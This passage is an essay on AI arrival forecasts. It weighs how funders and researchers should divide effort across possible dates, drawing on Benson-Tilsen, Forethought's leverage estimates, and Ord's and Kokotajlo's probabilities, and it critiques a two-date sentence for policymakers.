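Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who doubts that AGI is close, argues for looking even further ahead. He once put the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%, with a median around 2075, and stressed that these were very rough guesses. Systems have improved a great deal since, but his argument about funding doesn't depend on his dates. If all funders share the same correct forecast, early arrival is the most important case, and each funder supports only the few projects at the top of its list, then all the money goes to projects that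 would help within ten years, and a project that would help in 30 gets nothing.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks nobody could make AGI safe if it came within five years. He thinks people who can't help on that timescale should stop worrying about it and work on things that could help in 20 or 50 years. That conclusion depends on his pessimism about what anyone can achieve quickly. Someone who thought a few years of work could prevent a disaster might accept his forecast and still prepare for AGI arriving within five years.

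The simplest answer to both men's concerns is to divide the work. Ord asks only that somebody prepare for each plausible date, not that each person prepare for every date. For example, people inside AI companies may be able to change policies within months, while those who could build a new institution need years. Planners can use the probability before 2030 to help decide how large the first group should be, but not to work out whether the second group has ten years or thirty.

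### Where effort does most good

Many people who focus on early arrival do so because they expect to have more influence if AI comes soon. Forethought calls this leverage, meaning how much good an effort would do if AI arrived at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. Its research note compares three dates by which AI might take over AI research completely: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought describes its conclusions as rough and open to challenge.

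The leverage of work to stop AI systems from seizing power is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Forethought estimates that such a future would be 30% to 50% better if the transition came around 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a rapid transition makes it easier for a few people to gain extreme power. It also estimates that such a future would be 55% to 90% better if the transition came around 2035 than if it came around 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence by 2045. These percentages depend on political judgements that many readers would dispute.

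Someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may manage that. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. They also gain from waiting, because the effective altruism movement, which supports much of this work, has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be between two and six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027.

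According to the note, work against a takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, between 2028 and early 2036. A cut-off at 2030 would leave out most of that period. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, probably has the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years.

The forecast can still outweigh all of this. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance within three years and a 20% chance within five, which in early 2026 meant about 14% before 2030. On his forecast, a person would need up to six times as much leverage before 2030 as after it for the early cases to make up half of their expected impact. Kokotajlo gives TED-AI a roughly 40% chance before 2030, so one and a half times as much leverage would be enough. The two forecasts are for different milestones, but the two men also have different expectations, and a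 modest advantage in leverage would be enough on Kokotajlo's forecast but not on Ord's.

Another writer applied this weighting to the decision to take a master's degree. After adjusting for leverage, the writer's forecast had 24% of its weight in 2029 to 2032, 19% in 2033 to 2036 and 13% later, leaving 44% for earlier dates. Because the 44% is reweighted, it isn't a forecast. The writer compared taking the degree to staying away from a fire to return with a better hose, and thought these weights made it a poor choice.

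### Two dates in one sentence

Ord has suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This wording uses two dates and no percentages. He offered it as an improvement on a reader's version, and said he didn't yet know the best way to communicate the uncertainty.

The sentence is better than a single year. It gives a minister warning that early arrival is possible but not certain, so nobody could fairly call it wrong if AI had not arrived by the end of 2030. It also shows that the decade after 2030 matters.

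However, its first half is too weak to plan with, because "can't rule out" is true of both a 1% chance and a 60% chance. By April 2026 Kokotajlo thought TED-AI more likely than not before 2030, and "can't rule out" would make him sound like a sceptic. A ministry with a 20% threshold could not tell from the phrase whether to act.

The second half depends on who counts as a leading forecaster. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives at least a 76% chance before 2040, while Ord's own median of 2038 only just qualifies as "probably". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would disagree, since their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. "Probably" may also suggest near-certainty to some readers, although Ord leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century or never comes.

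Adding numbers and a name would fix most of this without making the sentence much longer. For Ord's early-2026 forecast, it could read "Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-seven chance of arriving before 2030 and an even chance by 2038."
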